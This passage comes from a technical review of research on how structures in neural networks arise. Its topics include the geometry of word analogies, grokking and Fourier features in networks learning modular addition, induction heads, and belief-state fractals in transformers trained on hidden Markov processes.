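The logarithm matters because, without it, multiplying the two factors leaves an extra term for the product of the attributes, which is −1 for king and woman and +1 for man and queen. On that coordinate, king − man + woman gives −3 instead of queen's +1, so the four words no longer form a parallelogram. Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from the raw ratios of co-occurrence lose accuracy on analogies once they have enough dimensions to include such terms, while vectors built from logarithms do not. On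 Wikipedia they had to add 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, because the plain logarithm has the same problem with rare pairs that ruined the PMI score earlier. M avoids this problem by staying between −2 and 2.

Real vocabularies do not contain a word for every combination of attributes. In a simulated vocabulary with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise, and the analogies still worked. When they also removed all co-occurrences between the word pairs in the analogies, such as king and queen, from the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell. Other researchers had reported this in 2020. As with the circle of months, the gender pattern survives because every word that carries gender contributes to it, and the deleted pairs are only a tiny part of the total.

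An earlier paper, *Analogies Explained* (2019), had proved that the parallelograms follow from PMI when one word can paraphrase a combination of others, and it gave explicit error terms. Some other theories assumed that word meanings spread out evenly in all directions, which would give the PMI table a set of nearly equal eigenvalues. Korchinski and colleagues found that the actual eigenvalues vary widely.

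A word can have both a season and a gender, so the two derivations have to be compatible. Karkada and colleagues combined them in one model where season and attributes have independent effects, and the seasonal waves and the attributes occupied perpendicular sets of dimensions. The same vectors can therefore contain both the circle and the parallelograms.

### Distances along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) study curved representations without using statistics of text. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the days of the year with the number of days between them. They then assume that nearby values have similar directions in activation space, and ask what they can learn about the concept from the resulting curve.

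Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. If they represent values of a concept a small distance d apart, and s is about 1 − κd² for a constant κ, then the vectors are about √(2κ)·d apart. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the length of the same path in the concept. Straight-line distance in activation space may not be proportional, because a straight line can cut across a bend in the curve.

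They tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. The fit became very good (a correlation of 0.99) when they measured each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. They chose the logarithm after the plain calendar had failed, so the correlation is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the scale beforehand. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weak.

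Translation symmetry would give every decade the same length, so it does not easily account for the stretched years. The two results come from different models and different ways of extracting the years, so they do not directly contradict each other. A useful check would be whether recent years are also further apart in the co-occurrence table for GPT-2's training text.

The exponential fall-off doesn't fit the theorem either. At small distances d, its associations drop in proportion to d rather than d², so neighbouring points are about √d apart, and the measured length of the full curve grows without limit as the steps shrink. Keeping only the slowest waves removes this problem, which may partly explain why Modell and colleagues usually had to project onto a few dimensions before the distances matched. They suggest another reason, that similarity in the model is richer than any simple distance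 such as days on a calendar.

They also suggest, as a working hypothesis, that the bending occurs because it is useful. If a vector holds both a number z and its square, the next layer can compute any quadratic function of z with a weighted sum, which it could not do from z alone. The statistics of text explain the ripples without this hypothesis, but a network could still benefit from the ripples.

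### From word vectors to language models

The proofs cover only word-embedding models, but Karkada and colleagues argue that language models should follow the same curves, because they learn simple pair statistics early and build more complicated ones on top of them. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) comes closer to language models by analysing the task they train on, where concepts also emerge as principal components of the statistics of the training data.

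A theory that gives each word one fixed vector can't describe how context changes a word's representation. "May" is also a verb, so its word vector lies off the circle formed by the months, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes for their plots. In Gemma, "May" on its own stays off the circle through all the layers, but after "The month of the year is" it gradually moves onto the circle from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues leave this effect of context open, along with the geometry of hierarchical concepts, such as animals, mammals and dogs. Korchinski and colleagues list the same two open problems for analogies.

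The derivation also doesn't determine whether a language model treats the ring as continuous. It fixes only the positions of the words on the ring, so it is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B behaves like seven separate points.

### A circle with a cause but no part in the sum

A feature's shape can come from the statistics of text without the model using it to calculate. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14, and they located the addition inside the network. The model answers 82% of month questions correctly when the interval is at most a year.

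They first looked for the place where the model combines the month and the interval. For each quantity, they searched for a few directions such that moving the activation's component along them from one prompt to another changed the answer accordingly. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP of layer 18, this worked more than 95% of the time for both the month and the interval. Just after it, success for the month had dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer itself worked almost every time, so this MLP combines the two quantities. However, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

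They then moved the combined result into a plain addition prompt to check what it represented. Nine and 21 both mean September, so a model that rotated around a calendar would have lost the difference between them, but Llama had kept it. The addition prompt produced the ordinary sum in over 60% of cases, counting some answers that were too large by exactly 100, and it never produced a month. Even for prompts that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the correct sum (here 30) came out 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

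Feucht and colleagues found that the addition depends largely on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The neurons form groups, each of which represents the sum on its own circle, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a sum of 14, the group with period 2 indicates an even number, the group with period 10 indicates a last digit of 4, and groups with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even numbers shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours.

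Llama does use circles for numbers, but they reflect the base-10 system. The statistics that produce the month ring do not predict these circles, because an association that only fades with distance gives no special role to 10. The circles could still come from the statistics of text if numbers ten apart appear in similar contexts, since the association would then rise at distances that are multiples of ten.

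Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards. They did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February. The month circle appears at the answer's position only after the sum is complete, so if Llama uses the circle in this calculation, it most likely does so when converting the sum to a month.

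## Deriving features from the course of training

Training on addition itself, like the statistics of text, could have caused Llama's circles for sums. Researchers have studied this possibility mainly in very small networks that learn only addition modulo p, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The task has only p² questions, so they can train a network on some of them, test it on the rest and track every weight throughout training.

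### Grokking and the algorithm behind it

In 2022 Alethea Power and others at OpenAI trained small transformers on part of such an addition table. The networks soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions they had not seen. Much later, when the training loss was close to zero, accuracy on the unseen questions rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Power's group called this delayed success *grokking*.

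Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and others (2023) took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and holds the cosine and sine of that angle. It combines the angles of its two inputs with the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

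cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

For example, 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. Only two nonzero frequencies are distinct for this modulus, because frequencies 3 and 4 give the same cosines as frequencies 2 and 1.

| Answer c | Frequency 1: cos(2π(7 − c)/5) | Frequency 2: cos(4π(7 − c)/5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
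| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.69. Frequency 2 gives its lowest scores to the two wrong answers that scored highest under frequency 1, so adding it widens the lead to 2.5. The effect is much larger for larger p. Modulo 113, the lead is 0.0015 with frequency 1 alone and 56.5 with all 56 frequencies. Nanda and Chan's network used only a handful of them. Deleting those frequencies from the network ruined its answers, but deleting everything else did not.

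So researchers knew how the network added, but not why training had produced this method rather than a lookup table, which would have fitted the training questions just as well.

### The widest lead for a given size of weights

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) answered this for a simpler network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, u, v and w, and adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c.

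A network's *margin* is the amount by which its score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. Any network can widen its margin by scaling up all its weights, so margins should be compared with the total size of the weights held fixed. Wei and others proved in 2019 that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest margin possible for weights of that total size. Morwani and colleagues could therefore look for the network with the largest margin, and solved that problem exactly.

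In every solution, each neuron's three lists are cosine waves of the same frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in the network. The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons.

The single frequency follows from a short calculation. Averaged over all questions and wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over the frequencies j,

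where û(j) is the strength of wave j in the list u. The squares of all these strengths add up to a fixed budget. If a neuron spends a share s of the budget on one frequency, that frequency's term can reach a size proportional to s^(3/2). Splitting the budget equally between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/2)^(3/2) ≈ 0.71 of what one frequency gives, so the best neuron uses only one. The network as a whole still needs all the frequencies, because the margin depends on the strongest wrong answer, and the full set leaves the wrong answers tied, as in the last column of the table.

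Morwani and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 71. The networks approached the predicted margin, and almost all the power in each neuron's weights was at one frequency. When the team used a ReLU and ordinary weight decay instead, about 90% of the power was at one frequency. Morwani and colleagues also extended the theorem to other operations, such as combining permutations of up to five objects. For these operations, the features are irreducible representations, which play the role that waves play in addition.

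The theorem explains the choice of solution, but under conditions that differ from normal training. Its penalty uses the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas weight decay uses squares. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, and the cubic penalty matches this growth, which lets the proof treat neurons one at a time. The theorem also assumes that the network trains on every question, so it cannot cover grokking. It describes only the best final network and does not show that training reaches it.

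### One frequency after another

*Alternating Gradient Flows* gives a theory of how two-layer networks train when their starting weights are tiny. A neuron with tiny weights, called "dormant", hardly affects the output, and the direction of its weights changes much faster than their size. Each dormant neuron first turns towards the pattern that best matches the network's remaining error. The first to grow large becomes active, and the active neurons together reduce the loss as far as they can. The other dormant neurons then turn towards the error that is left. The loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between them.

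For modular addition, the theory represents the number a as a fixed list of p numbers shifted by a places. It predicts that the network learns the waves that make up this list one at a time, strongest first. After each wave is learned, the loss should equal the sum of the squared strengths of the remaining waves, divided by p. The test used p = 20, 18 neurons and a list made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. For these values, the formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and 0 after each successive wave. The estimated wait before a wave appears is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a wave half as strong takes about eight times as long. A simulation of the theory closely matched ordinary gradient descent.

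The usual encoding of a number is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. All frequencies in this encoding are equally strong, so strength cannot determine the order in which the network learns them. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) studies this case in a network that multiplies its inputs together. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, learning becomes greedy, and each frequency learned lowers the normalised loss by 1/p. Like the margin theorem, this result assumes that the network trains on every question.

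These step-by-step accounts need very small starting weights. The proof that alternating steps reproduce gradient descent covers only a simple kind of linear network. For modular addition, the researchers assumed that a whole group of neurons becomes active together. They also note that real loss curves do not always fall in visible steps.

### Competition between frequencies in a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, came closer to standard practice by using cross-entropy loss and a ReLU. Their main network had 512 neurons and learned all 529 sums modulo 23. Each neuron added ξ_c · ReLU(θ_a + θ_b) to the score of answer c, using the same input weights θ for both numbers, a and b.

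After training, both lists of weights were almost perfect waves:

θ_j = α cos(2πkj/p + φ), ξ_j = β cos(2πkj/p + ψ).

Each neuron had one frequency k, and its output phase ψ was twice its input phase φ. All 11 frequencies appeared among the neurons. Neurons that shared a frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle, and the strengths α and β varied little between neurons.

To explain why this arrangement adds correctly, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a square. With ω = 2πk/p, a neuron's contribution is then proportional to

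cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the score that Nanda and Chan's group found. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase, so they cancel across neurons with well-spread phases. Four neurons with phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are enough. Doubling these phases gives four evenly spaced angles, and quadrupling them gives 0° and 180° twice each, so each noise term sums to zero across the four neurons.

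The factor in front of the brackets contains no phase, so it does not cancel. When all the frequencies are added up, it leaves smaller false peaks at a + a and b + b. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores, up to a common scale, are 1.5 for the right answer, 2; 0.25 for 1 and 3, which are 3 + 3 and 4 + 4; and −1 for 0 and 4. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights increase its margin. In Morwani and colleagues' networks, the two inputs have separate weights, so there is a second phase to average over and the false peaks disappear.

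Spreading the neurons across more frequencies also lowers the loss. He et al. built networks of 128 neurons by hand, with weights of a fixed size, and measured a loss of 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

An experiment gives some support for using the square in place of the ReLU. Without retraining, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions. The network still got every sum right with |x|, x² or x⁴, but only about 4% right with x or x³, the rate for guessing among 23 answers. This is because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the x part cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases.

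**How does a neuron end up with one frequency?** Random starting weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues track each one separately, through its two strengths and its misalignment D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small and the activation is a square,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D, dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

and D itself moves towards zero. If two frequencies start equally strong with misalignments of 20° and 60°, they begin growing at relative rates of 0.94 and 0.5. The lead then compounds, because stronger waves grow faster and align faster. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, since the random starting weights pick the winner.

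| Regularity | With a ReLU | With a square |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency per neuron | Observed, with faint traces at multiples of the main frequency | Proved to persist early in training, if the neuron starts with one |
| Output phase is twice the input phase | Observed | Proved for a simplified version of training |
| Noise cancels across neurons | Supported by the swapping experiment | Proved, if frequencies and phases are perfectly balanced |
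| The best-aligned frequency wins | No proof | Observed, and proved for equal starting strengths |

For the ReLU, He and colleagues also calculated how strongly the gradient pushes a neuron towards multiples of its main frequency. The push towards the r-th multiple is weaker by a factor of about r², which fits the faint traces of these multiples. Networks with the square activation are easier to analyse but harder to train, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest and make training unstable.

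Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, constructed cases in which one neuron trained alone does not settle on one frequency, and this remains true under several natural training rules. These cases are consistent with the theorem of He and colleagues, which concerns small random starting weights and allows exceptions, and with that of Morwani and colleagues, which needs a wide network. So whether a neuron settles on one frequency depends on the conditions of training as well as on the task.

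Two other results suggest that the same process operates in slightly richer settings. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), the frequencies in the final weights of a network trained on addition modulo 97 also appeared in how its weights moved during training. The same held for multiplication, which becomes addition after taking discrete logarithms. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron in a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task almost perfectly matched the wave predicted by an earlier theoretical construction, though this is only one neuron.

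### Why generalisation comes late

Most of these derivations assume the network is trained on every sum, so they leave out the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, which made the subject famous. He et al. also trained on a random 75% of the sums, with strong weight decay, and divided the training into three stages.

The network first memorised, reaching 100% on the training questions and about 70% on the others. It treats a + b and b + a identically, so it could answer an unseen question if the training set contained the same sum in reverse order. It failed on the questions it had seen in neither order. During this stage all the frequencies in a neuron grew, and one became stronger than the others, which remained. In the second stage, minimising the loss still pushed the weights up, while weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies, and the test loss fell sharply. After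 about 10,000 steps the training loss was nearly zero and weight decay acted almost alone. It slowly removed what was left of the weaker frequencies as test accuracy rose gradually towards 100%. He and colleagues base this account on measurements during training and do not prove it.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a more general result about the period after memorisation, which its smallest example illustrates. A model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Its loss, (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1), and gradient descent increases both equally until they reach about (0, 2), within ten steps. The model now fits its one example but ignores x₁, so it cannot add. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line to the point nearest the origin, (1, 1), where the model adds correctly. This takes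 a few hundred steps, or more if weight decay is weaker.

Musat proves that near the set of weights with zero loss, gradient descent on the loss moves the weights straight toward that set. The loss therefore only keeps the weights near the set, and weight decay determines how they move along it. The proof assumes a smooth network trained on squared error, with at least as many weights as output values to fit, and a vanishingly small weight decay. In small networks learning modular addition, the measured weight updates matched the predicted direction best during grokking.

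The theorem doesn't guarantee that the smallest weights give the right rule. If the correct rule in Musat's example were 2x₁, the training example would be the same and weight decay would still lead to (1, 1), which would be wrong. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues' theorem suggests why small weights and correct answers go together, since waves give the widest margin for their size, but it assumes a different penalty and a complete set of questions.

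### Where the waves come from

Earlier researchers had already found waves in trained networks, so He and colleagues wrote their equations in terms of waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that a theory should derive the waves, not assume them. The objection doesn't invalidate the earlier proofs, because any list of p numbers can be written exactly as a sum of waves. But a researcher facing an unfamiliar task would not know which coordinates to use.

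For each first number a, Wang and colleagues tabulate how often each pair of second number and answer occurs in the training data. Modulo 5 with a = 1, the pairs are (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 0), each with probability 1/5. Multiplying a list of five numbers by this table shifts the list by one place and divides it by 5. The table for a = 2 shifts it by two places, and so on. These tables are circulant, like the table of months, so they all share the same eigenvectors, the waves. Here the circulant pattern comes from the addition rule rather than from word counts.

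Wang and colleagues then show that when the starting weights are small, the gradient depends on the data mainly through these tables. Each wave in a neuron therefore evolves separately, and the fastest-growing one becomes dominant if it outpaces weight decay. They trained a network of 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113 with a tenth of the training labels randomised. Without weight decay, the network memorised the whole training set and got none of the unseen questions right. With a moderate amount, it ignored the random labels and did well on unseen questions, and too much prevented it from learning.

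The theory also predicts which frequency each neuron will learn. Wang and colleagues ran their simplified equations and real training from the same starting weights, in a network of 50 neurons learning addition modulo 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted the same one for 93% of those. This is well above the one-third expected from guessing among the three possible frequencies, though the test was small.

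The counts also explain why, at the start of training, the loss falls faster on randomly labelled examples than on correct ones. In an addition table, two different questions that share a number never share an answer, but random labels sometimes coincide. When a tenth of the labels are random, a mislabelled example shares both a number and a label with about two others on average, while a correct one does so with about 0.2. Examples that match in this way reinforce one another early in training.

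They applied the method to XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, on the numbers from 0 to 63. The shared eigenvectors are then patterns of +1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis, and neurons in the trained network concentrated on single patterns, as predicted. This result doesn't favour the new theory over the older one, because these numbers form a finite group under XOR that meets the conditions of Morwani and colleagues' theorem for group operations, and that theorem gives the same patterns.

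Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training. Llama's frequencies also need a different explanation. When p is prime and every number has the standard encoding, no frequency is special, so the starting weights determine which ones the network learns. Llama's periods follow decimal notation, so its data must have favoured them. The theory in *Alternating Gradient Flows* allows for this, since a network should first learn the waves that are strongest in the encoding of its inputs. If text already gives number words strong waves of period 10, training on sums might build on them, but this conjecture needs testing in a model trained on text.

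### Induction heads

Researchers can also watch language models form circuits that are more general-purpose than those for addition. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Anna Petrova" and "Anna" appears again, the head makes "Petrova" more likely.

If "Anna Petrova" appears in a text and "Anna" appears again later, an induction head helps the model predict "Petrova". This takes two heads in successive layers. The head in the earlier layer copies some information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Petrova" records that it follows "Anna". At the second "Anna", the induction head attends to that position and copies the token there. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Olsson and others (2022)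 then followed more than thirty models through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared within a short window early in training. In the same window, the loss curve had a visible bump and the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. In small models without MLPs, switching off the heads removed most of this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mainly that the heads appeared at the same time as the ability improved.

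Bietti and others (2023) trained a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial sequences in which most tokens followed fixed statistics, but the token after any of a few trigger tokens depended on the sequence. The network learned the fixed statistics quickly and formed the induction head later. The paper showed that three large gradient steps, each on one weight matrix, can build the induction head. The first step trains the matrix that copies the answer, and the last trains the one that makes an earlier head attend to the previous token.

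Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) explained why the first head attends to the previous token. Their sequences come from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. They proved that the gradient for the first attention layer measures how much information pairs of positions share. A token shares most with its direct neighbour, because information can only be lost as it passes along a chain, so training strengthens attention to the previous token. Both proofs assume that the weights are trained in stages fixed in advance, so they cannot establish the order in which the parts form in ordinary training.

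Gautam Reddy (2023) studied why induction heads appear suddenly during training. He trained networks to label a new item after a sequence of labelled examples, which they could do either by memorising the classes or by looking back through the sequence. He traced the sudden appearance to three nested operations that the network learns one after another, and reproduced it in a model with very few parameters. Musat and others (2025) proved that the weights of another simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

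The stepwise theory in *Alternating Gradient Flows* also covers the related ability to fit a linear relationship to examples in the prompt. For a transformer with attention heads but no nonlinear functions, it predicts that the heads become active one at a time, each learning the strongest principal component of the inputs that no active head has yet captured. This prediction reproduces an earlier result and closely matches simulated training.

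All these models are far simpler than the ones Olsson's group studied. They have one or two layers, often with parts frozen or missing, and are trained on artificial sequences. But they reproduce the sudden appearance and the dependence on data, which makes it more plausible that the bump in real loss curves has a similar cause.

### How concept directions become parallel

Jiang and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that the vectors king − queen and man − woman become parallel at the end of training. Real networks seldom reach perfect alignment, and sometimes the alignment rises and then falls. In *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), Yang, Saxe and Latham solved a simple case exactly for the whole of training.

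Their inputs have two yes-or-no concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The shape direction for red objects is the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and the shape direction for blue objects is defined the same way. The alignment α is the cosine similarity between these two directions. A value of 1 means a probe fitted to red objects points in exactly the right direction for blue ones.

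Alignment falls when the data also contain an interaction pattern, which separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. Let ν be the strength of this interaction relative to that of shape, with ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the targets that the network must produce. In a linear network with one hidden layer, α ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, the final alignment is 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33. If either ν is zero, the alignment is 1. Separate yes-or-no labels for shape and colour have ν_y = 0, which is why earlier theories predicted perfect alignment. The next token of real text is a noisier target.

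Depth raises the final alignment when the targets are more aligned than the inputs. With the same numbers, the final alignment is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.48 with three and 0.53 with six, and it approaches 0.6, the alignment of the targets, as layers are added. The starting weights affect how alignment changes during training but not its final value. When shape outweighs the interaction overall, alignment overshoots its final value, and smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1. With very small starting weights, alignment can stay near 1 for so long that it looks permanent. Small image networks trained on shapes and colours showed the predicted effects of depth and starting weights.

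Yang and colleagues prove that, in a very wide two-layer network, a ReLU never strengthens a positive alignment and generally weakens it, so the directions are generally better aligned just before the ReLU than just after it. With a ReLU, the final alignment also depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. Alignment can be imperfect even with noise-free targets if the interaction in the inputs is stronger than the shape signal.

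They tested the weakening effect in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, using 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. They removed the nonlinear function from the MLP just before the final activations. Alignment between the language directions rose for all 18 language pairs, and probes carried over to new words at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The gain is small but in the predicted direction, even though the model is far from meeting the conditions of the proof.

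The theory doesn't explain why experiments on language models usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In the deep linear network, alignment changes steadily with depth from its value for the inputs towards its value for the targets, so it can rise or fall but cannot peak in the middle. Yang and colleagues' exact results cover either many layers without nonlinear functions or nonlinear functions with a single hidden layer. A language model has many layers with nonlinear functions, and its training text contains far more than two concepts.

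## Predicting a representation before looking for it

Researchers had seen the circle of months and the waves in addition networks before anyone derived them. The co-occurrence theory also started from a known shape, though it went on to make new predictions. Another group started from computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction. They first calculated what a network should contain, given the process that generated its training data, then trained the network and looked for it.

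### An observer's belief

The data come from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between a few states and produces a symbol at each step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The observer's *belief* is the probability of each state, given the symbols so far.

Take a process with two states, A and B. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and the other letter with probability 0.2. Suppose the belief is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the next symbol is "B". The observer first allows for a switch:

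A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Each number is then multiplied by the probability that the state would print "B":

A: 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148, B: 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208.

Dividing both by their sum, 0.356, gives the new belief, 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B. This is Bayes' rule. In general, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of moving from state i to state j and printing x. The belief η, written as a row of numbers, becomes

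η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

A belief about two states is a point on a line segment, and a belief about three is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each symbol moves every point in the triangle to a fixed new place inside it. Applying these moves repeatedly, in every order, often produces a fractal, a set that contains distorted copies of itself.

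A belief can contain more than the probabilities of the next symbol. Suppose a process prints 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who has just started watching and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. One who sees "10" cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both observers think 0 and 1 are equally likely, but if the next digit is 0, the first then expects another 0 and the second expects a 1.

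### The fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on such symbols would hold the beliefs in linear form. There should be one matrix W and one list of constants c such that

W·activation + c ≈ belief

for every input. The activations would then contain the fractal as a flat image.

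Their main test used Mess3, a three-state process from a 2017 paper by Marzen and Crutchfield. At each step it stays in the same state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then prints the new state's own symbol 85% of the time. They trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next symbol, ran every possible input of up to ten symbols through it, and fitted W and c by least squares. The fitted image of the final layer closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02 in each probability.

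A matrix with this many weights might produce a fractal from any data, so they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted it again. All the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. With the original pairing, a regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%, and its error fell steadily as the network trained.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its beliefs and its next-symbol probabilities determine each other. The same is true of the two-state process. If b is the belief in A, the probability that the next symbol is "A" is 0.26 + 0.48b, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs matched distances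 in the network's representation with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit probabilities.

In this second fit, Shai and colleagues found the beliefs in the joined activations of all the layers, but not in any single layer. Their explanation is that the last layers can discard distinctions that do not affect the next symbol. That is plausible, but the theory had not predicted where the beliefs would be, and a regression on all the layers has several times as many weights to fit as a regression on one layer.

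### Could any good predictor pass?

A recurrent network cannot reread its input, so to predict as well as possible it must keep all the information from past symbols that helps predict future ones. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so it is only a hypothesis that transformers also keep this information. Even a perfect predictor need not represent the beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the three-bit process perfectly, and the beliefs were not linear in its activations. The linear representation in trained networks is therefore a result of training, and the prediction that it would appear could have failed.

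The opposite worry is that probes may recover the beliefs even where training did nothing to put them there. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four states and six symbols. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93 when the symbols revealed the state clearly and 0.78 when they hardly did. But probes on an untrained copy of the network did about as well. Probes on a plain list of the last four symbols did about as well in the easier cases and much better in the harder ones. This is probably because the last few symbols nearly determine the belief in these processes, and even a network with random weights passes them along.

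Clusters of activations did follow the true transitions between states better in the trained networks than in the untrained ones when the symbols were moderately informative, but not when they were very clear or very unclear. These results do not overturn the Mess3 finding, since the error there fell during training and Mess3 stays in a state for ten steps on average, which calls for a longer memory. But Shai and colleagues' controls did not include a list of recent symbols, which would have been a harder baseline to beat than shuffled beliefs.

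### What attention can compute

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, with each update depending on the last, while an attention head adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the closest approximation to the Bayesian belief that such a sum can produce. The approximation starts with the belief before any symbol arrives, then adds the shift each symbol would cause if it were the only one seen, weakened according to how many steps ago it appeared.

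In the two-state process, a single "A" raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.8, a shift of 0.3. Each further step multiplies this shift by 0.8, because the state may have switched.

| Symbols seen | Exact belief in A | Sum of separate shifts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, B | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| A, A | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| A, A, A | 0.95 | 1.23 |

The sum of shifts is close to the exact belief when the symbols disagree, but it exceeds 1 when they agree, so it is no longer a probability. Something after the attention head has to correct it. In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found a fractal after the attention head that matched the sum of shifts, and a different one after the MLP that matched the exact beliefs.

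The formula also predicts how quickly the head's attention weights fall with distance. In Mess3, the influence of evidence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, and the weights should shrink at the same rate. With x = 0.15, they should be multiplied by 0.55 for each position further back, and the measured weights followed this pattern almost regardless of which symbols the text contained.

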